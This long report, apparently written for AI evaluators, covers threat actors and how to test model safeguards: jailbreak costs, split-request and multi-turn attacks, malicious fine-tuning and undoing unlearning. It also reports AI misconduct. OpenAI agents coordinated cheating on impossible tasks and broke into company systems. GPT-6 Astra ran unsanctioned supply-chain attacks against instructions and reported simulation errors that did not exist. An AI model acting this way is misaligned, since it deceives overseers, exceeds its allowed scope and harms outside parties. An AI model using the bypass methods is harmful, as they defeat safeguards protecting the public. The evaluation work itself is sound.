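The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines a "non-state external threat" as a hostile operation by non-state actors comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on it. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. The definition matches RAND's OC3, except that it leaves out insiders and gives the budget in euros.

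The Code defines "insider threats" more broadly than RAND does. Its definition includes accidental leaks, as well as hostile operations by staff, by spies who get hired, and by AI models with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI's agents behaved much like insiders in the summer of 2026. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating on impossible tasks. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, and they later used it while breaking into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Whether the operation was "hostile" is debatable, since the agents were trying to do well on a test, but they had an insider's access and used it against the company.

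Companies that sign the Code must set a Security Goal that specifies which threat actors their security should stop. These must include insiders, non-state external threats and "other expected threat actors". States fall under the last phrase, so a company includes them only if it expects them to be a threat. The Security Goal concerns theft and unauthorised access, so a company that reused it as a list of possible misusers would leave out its paying customers. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download the better one instead.

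### Which attackers developers can keep out

RAND pairs each attacker level with a security level. A company at security level 3, or SL3, can probably stop an OC3 operation, and so on up the scale. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which it defines as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

There is little public evidence about which security level companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI, gave her own estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She said nobody had stated this publicly. Anthropic has claimed somewhat more. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post, quotes the company's claim to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by organised crime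 and corporate spies. That would put Anthropic near SL3 against outsiders. The claim covers insiders less fully, because Anthropic's security standard excludes the most sophisticated of them.

Few people claim that companies can stop a determined state. AI Lab Watch, which follows companies' safety practices, judged that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were on track to do so by 2027. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the measures needed at the two highest security levels may be impossible without government help. The highest level had no detailed standard until Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

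Companies have been improving their security, partly because their own models have made them more cautious. In August, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, isolated test environments and more monitoring in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

None of this is an independent audit of a company's defences. Until one is public, an evaluator can reasonably assume that a frontier developer will stop most amateurs and opportunists from stealing the weights, that a large criminal group might succeed, and that a leading state probably would if it made the theft a priority. State intelligence services therefore belong on the list as possible thieves, even if the company has no plan to share the weights with anyone outside.

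### How an actor gains more access

An attacker's access can change, most completely when a model leaks and everyone can do what a thief could. RAND knew of one case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Its sources describe a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Thefts by states are unlikely to become public, so the small number of known leaks is little guide to how often states steal models. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been revealed.

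An outsider can gain an insider's access through bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired. RAND includes all three among its 38 routes to stealing weights. It required each route to have evidence of a successful attack on some digital system or, failing that, expert judgement that the route was real or likely. The list therefore shows that bribery is practical, but not how often anyone has tried it on an AI company. In the 2026 report, workshop participants ranked human intelligence, which covers bribery and infiltration, as the most serious threat to research know-how. Weights are harder to smuggle out this way because they take up terabytes and an employee can't memorise them.

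A stranger who compromises an account gets the same access as its owner. If the owner is an approved customer, that includes looser safeguards, which the stranger gets without being vetted. Experts consulted for the 2026 report rated exploiting exposed passwords and keys, and tricking staff into giving up access, as feasible even for attackers at OC1. They were rating single steps against companies that protect research know-how, so a complete attack could still be much harder. But an approved customer may be a hospital or a small laboratory with weaker security than an AI company. An evaluator should consider that the person using an approved account may be neither skilled nor honest, whatever the vetting found.

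Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, they collect many of the model's answers and train another model on them. They then hold the new model's weights, which the original developer can't control. According to The Next Web's article on Claude's misuse, Anthropic's September report accuses Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. These accusations come from a competitor, but Anthropic has changed its products in response to this kind of threat. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 passed certain requests related to distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8.

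How dangerous the copy is depends partly on the answers the attackers collected. Filters that keep weapons advice out of the answers also keep it out of the copy's training data, but more general skills, such as writing code or planning experiments, could still carry over. To match this attacker, an evaluator would have to collect answers through ordinary accounts, train a model on them and test it. That is expensive, and a cheaper substitute is to test the models that accused companies have already released.

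### Common mistakes in the list

The list should include more than ordinary users, because a company gives many other people access with weaker safeguards, sometimes without realising it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such group. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. An actor list based on the company's published safeguards would have missed this gap, so the evaluator should ask for records of where the filters actually ran.

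Outside testers are another easily forgotten group. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, got into real computer systems because a contractor had misconfigured the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, after it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The models did the damage in these cases, but anyone who took over a tester's account or machines would have had the same unguarded model.

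Employees may also be able to use models that no customer has. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic has a more capable internal model, which the company described as one of many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. An evaluation that tests only the product about to launch will understate what a malicious employee could do.

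Another mistake is to write the list at launch and never update it. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty selected organisations, and by 9 June it had released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Safeguards also change. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 did not. The EU Code requires companies to reassess their safety framework at least every twelve months after releasing a model, and to consider how they expect people to use the model over the following year. Twelve months is too long if access can widen in nine weeks. Companies would do better to review the list whenever they add a class of customer, relax a filter, offer fine-tuning, or discover a theft.

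Evaluators also go wrong when they treat a skilled group as one novice. If "several" in RAND's definitions means three, the single attacker at OC1 has three days of labour and the ten professionals at OC3 have about 900 days. The group can also divide the work, with one member getting past the safeguards and another, who knows the subject, judging whether the answers are right.

Studies of novices can give a misleading picture of more capable actors. CSIS cites one study in which novices with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with novices who had only the internet. In a later laboratory trial with 153 novices, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a series of steps. But in August 2026, a team of expert researchers used specialised models to design thousands of genomes for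 viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison, and the experts' result doesn't show how much they gained from AI. It does show that finding no significant effect among novices is weak evidence about a well-equipped laboratory.

CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without the model. Evaluators can recruit novices and experts easily enough, but they can't recruit a hostile state, so they have to rely on people who have done comparable work for a government to estimate what the model would have added.

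## Test what customers of the deployed service can obtain

Ordinary users, approved customers and fine-tuning customers reach the model only through the company's service. When evaluators find that a helpful-only model can do something dangerous, the company can reply that the result overstates what these people could do. The reply depends on four claims:

- These attackers have only the service.
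- The safeguards withhold most dangerous help.
- Getting past the safeguards costs more than the attackers can spend, or spoils the answers.
- The safeguards stay on.

If all four claims are true, a model could do very well on a dangerous task in the laboratory and still give customers almost no help with it. This conclusion follows from the claims, so the company needs evidence for each one, and that evidence will differ between models.

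### The attackers have only the service

Much of the known misuse fits this claim. The state-linked groups in Anthropic's September report, for instance, used models that anyone could buy. But an attacker who steals nothing can still use other companies' models and download open-weight ones that refuse very little.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who has a strong model with safeguards and a weak model without them. The attacker splits a dangerous task into parts that look harmless, gets the strong model's help with the parts, and has the weak model assemble the answer. In a similar real case cited in the paper, a man who set off a vehicle bomb in Las Vegas in January 2025 had first asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and Arizona's fireworks law, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb.

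To measure the attacker's gain, Brown and colleagues needed questions that the weak model got wrong, a guarded model refused, and a strong model could answer if it did not refuse. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. The table gives the share of these questions that the attacker answered correctly.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best other jailbreak | Split requests |
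|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Splitting the requests made the most difference with GPT-5, which resisted the other attacks best. It refused nearly every question in the set but answered about 48% of the harmless-looking parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused far less to begin with, and ordinary jailbreaks worked better on it.

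The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates how much GPT-5 helped the attacker. The original test offered four answers to each question, so guessing scores about 25%, and the weak model alone did about that well. Brown and colleagues correctly define uplift as the attacker's score minus the weak model's score, so GPT-5 added roughly 25 points. The question set is also small, and its answer key came from agreement among three strong models, so the key may contain mistakes that all three share.

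Still, the result undermines any test that treats each conversation separately. Brown and colleagues found that defences that track an account over time show promise, although an attacker might respond by switching accounts. OpenAI says it has made Astra's safeguards better at using context from several conversations. To test such a defence, evaluators need ordinary accounts that the company has not exempted from monitoring, enough time for suspicion to build up, and permission to use other models alongside the one they are testing.

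### The safeguards withhold most dangerous help

Companies publish refusal rates as evidence for this claim. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still got through. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once nearly 60% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that stops one version of a request will often stop the next, and the company may ban the account. The refusal rate for one round of requests therefore doesn't show how a persistent attacker would do.

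According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco's security researchers tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 longer conversations to measure how much persistence helps an attacker. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded a few per cent of the time with single prompts and nearly 25% of the time in conversations. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from about 18% to 73%. Attacks on Claude models succeeded less often, but the rates still rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%.

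Longer conversations did not always favour the attacker. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted single-prompt attacks relatively poorly but had the lowest attack success rate of all the models, about 8%, in conversations. A buyer who compared only single-prompt scores would have ranked it wrongly. Settings also affected the results, as attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time in its default mode and about half as often with its reasoning mode on.

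An evaluator should test the settings that customers get, including any cheaper or faster mode, because a company could truthfully report test results for its safest setting while most of its customers use another. The evaluator should also let testers respond to a refusal as a real attacker would.

### Getting past the safeguards costs too much

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts a price on finding universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, combined publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, with experts guiding 500 of them.

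Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI reports the cost for those models as above $14,200. On RAND's scale of attackers, a hobbyist with $1,000 could have paid for the search on Grok or Gemini. The search on the other two would have exceeded a lone professional's $10,000 budget but used less than 2% of a criminal group's $1 million. RAND's levels describe break-ins, so this comparison covers only money, not skill.

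FAR.AI calls its attacks basic, so a more skilled team might have found a way past Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less. An attacker who would accept dangerous help from any model can also choose the one whose safeguards are cheapest to get past. Strong safeguards on one service therefore limit how much that service adds to overall risk, but they may do little to stop that attacker.

Other testers report their effort in hours. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Digital Today reported that in 2026 AISI needed about six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5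 that worked on all the malicious prompts its testers had prepared.

Six hours of expert work may be more than a casual user can manage, but it would hardly slow a criminal group. Only the first person to find a jailbreak has to do that work. If that person publishes it, others only need to copy it, until the company blocks it. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to deploy, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

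A long search that finds no jailbreak is good evidence about the testers and the version they tested, but the result may not hold for a different version or a larger group of testers. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that outside testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype of its filters without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and invited the public to attack it. Within about a week, four people had passed every level of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

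### Getting past the safeguards spoils the answers

An attacker who gets an answer may get a worse one than the model could have given. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Marking answers to dangerous questions takes rare expertise, so they trained or instructed open-weight Llama models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then tried eight kinds of attack and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded the mathematics problems to sound harmful and relied on the model's own refusals.

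They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%. Nikolić and colleagues found losses of up to 92% in mathematics. Other attacks reduced accuracy little or not at all, despite getting past refusals about as often. The tax covers only the questions that the model answered, so an evaluator also needs the attack's success rate. If an attack gets an answer half the time, and 45% of those answers are correct, the attacker gets correct answers to only 22.5% of the questions.

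Nikolić and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the drop in performance that jailbreaks cause has since shrunk. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and two other Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Across five multiple-choice science tests, the small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting.

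These averages include attacks that a sensible attacker would abandon. The strongest attack lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 2% at that setting. It also got 92–100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's filters, depending on the model. Making the attack better at evading the filter did not make the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. This result is more credible because Anthropic would have gained from the opposite one.

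The tax may still matter for long tasks. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning (by 21.8% on the most demanding test, against 12.0% on the least demanding). In a preliminary experiment with a many-step agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced a helpful-only Opus 4.6's performance by 40% on average. A loss that large could hinder someone who needs a model to carry out a whole attack. But the 40% figure is an average from a small experiment, and an evaluator who wants to rely on the tax would have to measure it on the dangerous task, using the best jailbreak the testers can find.

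### The safeguards stay on

Companies use several safeguards at once, partly so that one failure does not expose everything. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. That still leaves some settings unmonitored, and Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its classifiers shows that a company can fail to notice where its own filters aren't running.

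Safeguards also vary between accounts. OpenAI can make Astra refuse more readily for users it has flagged as high risk, according to the model's system card. This is a good idea, but a tester on a flagged account will be refused more often than an attacker who has just signed up.

The claim matters most when the protection comes from filters rather than the model's own refusals. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three Claude Opus models returned a blank reply in 68–79% of turns when an AI agent pressed them for dangerous chemical or biological help. The researchers think a filter probably dropped the replies before they reached the user.

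A separate test put 200 open-ended technical questions to 12 commercial models, and another AI model scored how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 100. Multiplying a model's average score by the share of questions it answered gives its "expected harm", where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.9, compared with 69.6 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nearly all of Opus 4.8's protection came from a filter that returned blank replies. If the filter were missing and the model answered those questions as harmfully as the others, its score would rise to 77.2, worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

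### Whether FUSE sets an upper limit for novices

FUSE is a framework for measuring a model's dangerous knowledge, its resistance to pressure and the harm in its answers in one run. The assumed attacker understands science in general but has no expertise in the dangerous field and no laboratory, and can only query a commercial model. Jin and colleagues say that the test "conservatively bounds" the uplift available to such an attacker who uses red-team templates to write requests.

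Some features of the design support the claim. The prompts draw on material that experts prepared, and an automated agent chooses how to press the model further after each reply, so the simulated novice has better help than most real novices. The AI judge also rated the harm in answers 18.4 points higher than three human experts did, so its scores are more likely to overstate the harm than understate it.

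Other features make the model look safer than it is. Each attempt to wear down a model lasts only five rounds, but a real attacker can continue for weeks or switch to another service. The test gives blank replies nearly full marks, although an attacker who gets one can try again. In this part of the test, the AI judge also rated the models' resistance 23.8 points higher than the human experts did. The gap was about 40 points for conversations that the judge itself called unsafe, where a cautious test should be strictest.

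FUSE also doesn't measure uplift, because it never compares what people achieve with the model and without it. As part of the harm score, an AI judge rates whether an answer goes beyond public sources, but that rating is a poor substitute for a comparison group. FUSE's results are therefore not an upper limit on what a novice could gain. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, and FUSE is better suited to that. For example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical average scores for knowledge but were 29.7 points apart on resistance.

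### Measure the model, then the safeguards

The evaluator should first test the helpful-only model's ability, with the safeguards off, and then test the safeguards. Without the ability result, a test of the service is hard to interpret. That result also shows how much to test the safeguards, since a large test of the filters would waste money if the model can't do the dangerous task. OpenAI followed this order in August 2026, scaling up its tests of the safeguards when early results meant that it could not rule out critical cyber ability in Astra.

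For the safeguard test, the company gives a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) the same access a customer has. The team should include someone who can get past safeguards and someone who knows the dangerous subject well enough to judge the answers. Both tests should use the same tasks so that the evaluator can compare what the model can do with what the red team obtained.

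The report should state the team's hours, budget and skill, what it knew about the safeguards, how many accounts it used, and whether the company could ban them. For example, it might say, "Three people experienced in attacking AI models and one virologist spent 400 hours and $20,000, using ordinary accounts that the company was free to ban. The helpful-only model completed 41 of 50 tasks. The team's best attack got the deployed service to complete 6 of them." A reader can compare that effort with a particular attacker's, which isn't possible if the report says only that "extensive red-teaming found no serious problems."

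Testing the model without its safeguards, as well as the guarded version customers use, helps a company prepare for new jailbreaks. If somebody publishes one a week after launch, the company will urgently need to know how much harm it allows. The company will already have an estimate from the earlier test, so it won't have to start testing while the jailbreak spreads.

The two results can also go out of date at different times. If the company changes its filters, it can repeat the red-team test and keep the ability result. Better prompting or new tools can make the ability result too low even when the safeguards haven't changed. If the red team gets better help from the guarded service than the evaluators got from the helpful-only model, the evaluators know their own elicitation was poor.

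The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale also needs both measurements. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes a model about as capable in cyberattacks as one running without safeguards. Evaluators cannot give that score with confidence unless someone has tested the model without safeguards.

If an outside evaluator can't get a helpful-only model, they can test only the safeguards and use the company's own result for the model's abilities, as long as the report makes clear who measured what.

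### How to read a result with the safeguards off

In September 2026, AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model a difficult hacking exercise with a specified target. In most scenarios the model began with notes from earlier failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, including internet access that appeared to be on by accident, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

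AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders to solve the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that the target depends on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra tried to deliver such code in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

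These percentages measure conduct as well as ability, because nobody told the models to attack outsiders. Astra's 29.2% counts only cases in which it chose a target outside the exercise and then completed the steps of the attack. A model that was able to do this but stayed within the rules would score zero, so GPT-5.5's zero may reflect restraint, inability or both.

Another part of the test partly separates Astra's ability from its conduct. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, it reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. One sentence could not have removed Astra's ability to carry out the attack, so the fall was a change in conduct. The 4 remaining cases are worrying because Astra attacked despite clear instructions.

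The result is harder to interpret because Astra often reasoned about whether parts of its environment were simulated, and sometimes gave that possibility as a reason to go ahead. AISI thinks this may explain some of the behaviour. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and it reported errors in the simulation that AISI checked and found did not exist.

The 29.2% figure does not show how often customers will see this behaviour. AISI designed the scenarios to make it likely, and believes OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of it, but did not measure how much. To find out, a tester would have to run the same scenarios through a customer's account with the classifiers on. The figure may be too low in one respect, because some runs ended while the model was still stuck at an early stage.

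The figure is also of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who deliberately uses Astra. They would ask for the attack, so whether the model would do it unprompted matters less than whether the safeguards would stop it. The finding is more relevant to an honest customer, such as a security firm that gives Astra a legitimate exercise and doesn't want it to attack strangers.

A later AISI test comes closer to measuring ability alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI told the models to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

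The safeguards were off in this test too, and the network had no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, according to AISI's researchers, a real attacker would have to deal with the safeguards and monitoring, get into the network, and avoid its defenders or act faster than they do. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

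The models had no internet access in Zero Energy. In another exercise, which tested seven models, AISI gave them internet access to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and also turned off the classifiers. Turning off the classifiers is harder to justify on those grounds, because an attacker with an ordinary account can't do that. Results with the classifiers off apply to an attacker who already has a reliable way past them. Finding out how many customers have one requires testing the classifiers.

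### Customers who can fine-tune the model

A customer who fine-tunes a model through the company's interface uploads training examples. The company runs the training on its servers and gives the customer access to a private version of the model, but not to the weights.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals, though by less, so a customer can make a model less safe without meaning to.

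Fine-tuning may also avoid the jailbreak tax. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhan, Fang and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 340 examples, then got past its refusals 95% of the time and found no loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks. Nikolić and colleagues also tested fine-tuning attacks, but only on Llama models they could retrain themselves, so their study doesn't show what a company's checks would have stopped.

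Companies responded with screening. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced that automated systems would check customers' training data for unsafe material. It later added safety tests that can block a customer from using the finished model. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues produced a version of GPT-4 that acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Checks of the training data, safety tests and filters on the model's inputs and outputs all failed to catch it. All three studies used models that are now old, and companies may have improved their checks since, so the same attacks may not work today.

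A matched test has to use the same interface and checks that customers face. If the company lets evaluators bypass screening, they will learn what fine-tuning can do to the model but not whether a customer could achieve the same result. The test should cover both an honest customer with harmless business data and a malicious one who changes the data after each rejection.

The evaluator should measure refusals and dangerous abilities before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as remove a refusal. They should also check whether the usual filters and monitoring still run on the customer's private version, and include any that do in the test. The results should record how many training jobs the company rejected, what the successful ones cost, and whether anyone at the company noticed the attempts. If the company offers fine-tuning only on an older or smaller model,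 the evaluator should run this test on that model, even if the company has a stronger one.

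## Test what someone who holds the weights can obtain

A fine-tuning customer gets a private version of the model, but the company still runs it and can switch it off. Someone who has stolen the weights, or downloaded them after an open release, runs the model on their own machines. Many researchers argue that black-box tests understate what such a person could do. Whoever holds the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards, then retrain the model and build better tools around it, which may give it abilities that no tester saw in the service. Nobody can recall the copy, and a reassuring test of the service shows little about the danger once the weights are out.

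If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain them. If it keeps them private, whether they get out depends on its security, which will probably stop amateurs but not a leading state that makes the theft a priority. The risk also depends on what someone with the weights could do, which evaluators can test before any theft or release.

### Removing the safeguards

Filters are the easiest safeguard to remove. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can turn them off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. That leaves the safeguards the developer trained into the weights, which are usually refusals and sometimes also unlearning, further training that aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

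Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how well unlearning resists attacks. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to suppress biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that another team had published, for 65 models in total. Then they ran 11 attacks on each. Five changed only the model's input text, and six altered its weights or internal activity.

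The most successful unlearning method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best text attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester with black-box access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model itself brought the score back to 66%. Each fine-tuning attack needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Only one unlearning method resisted fine-tuning well, but it cut the model's score on a conversation test from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

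Later defences have done better, but not well enough to stop a determined attacker. In their 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues report that the best defence withstood several hundred steps of fine-tuning by people other than its inventors. They add that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that withstands thousands of steps.

These costs apply mainly to small models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mostly from well-resourced attackers. But if one such team publishes a copy without safeguards, people with much less skill can download it. Many such copies of smaller models already exist. When a thief keeps a stolen model secret, others can't get a copy this way.

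According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the worry is highly motivated attackers. The report also warns that such attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which they can reach only as customers.

### Using attacks on the weights to predict other attacks

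Che and colleagues also asked whether attacks on a model's weights could help evaluators predict text attacks that nobody has invented yet. This matters to a company that never intends to release its weights, because its customers can send only text.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five text attacks. Team members from AISI then ran a harder test, using a private text attack that their colleagues could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. Results from some of the milder attacks on the weights also tended to rise and fall with those from the text attacks. When the researchers used both kinds of result to predict the result of the worst text attack, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

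The 65 models all come from one small model, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they vary less than 65 unrelated models would. In a separate experiment on refusals, fine-tuning again tended to beat the text attacks, but the experiment covered only nine models and showed no clear correlation between the two kinds of attack.

Fine-tuning results are therefore better used as a cautious upper estimate than as a forecast. For the model that had best unlearned biology, fine-tuning recovered a score of 66%, while text attacks recovered only 28%. A company that planned its safeguards around the 66% figure would be prepared for most new jailbreaks, but it would be wrong to say that its customers could get that much from the model today.

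### OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model

Removing safeguards can reveal only what a model already knows, so the claim that retraining adds new ability needs separate evidence. The best-documented test comes from OpenAI. Before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

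They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They did two kinds of malicious fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training system, which no outside attacker has. Anti-refusal training brought the model's refusals of harmful requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then used capability training to try to make the model better at biology or hacking.

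For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser and gave it biology questions from public and private collections, along with practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They tested it on four of OpenAI's own evaluations:

- finding errors in published laboratory protocols
- solving problems in 52 protocols that scientists had written up from their own work
- multiple-choice questions on practical know-how
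- long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon

On the written answers, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The fine-tuned version scored above OpenAI's baseline for human experts. It still scored below the experts at finding faults in protocols, even though the team trained it specifically for that.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, its strong closed model at the time. For biology it used a helpful-only version of o3, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the test of practical know-how and scored lower on the other three. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average.

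The hacking results were weaker. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on harder, professional-level puzzles it had not seen. Any improvement was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, neither the model nor o3 could complete an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues think the training added little because the original model had never refused these tasks, browsing rarely helped, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such general skills.

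Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the strongest of the four in biology, but mostly by small margins. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI then released the weights.

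The comparison with other open models supports this conclusion better than it might seem to, because OpenAI gave the special training only to its own model, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because it shows that gpt-oss was below High only if OpenAI had rated o3 correctly and the tests rank models by real danger. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, so the threshold was probably not far away.

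The study may also have underestimated what someone with more data or better tools could get from the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were basic, and that they did not restore the biology text OpenAI had filtered out before training.

Outside researchers have mostly presented the study as an example for other developers to follow. In a 2026 survey that deals largely with models from 2025, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Che and colleagues had noted earlier that Meta did not report one for Llama 2 or Llama 3.

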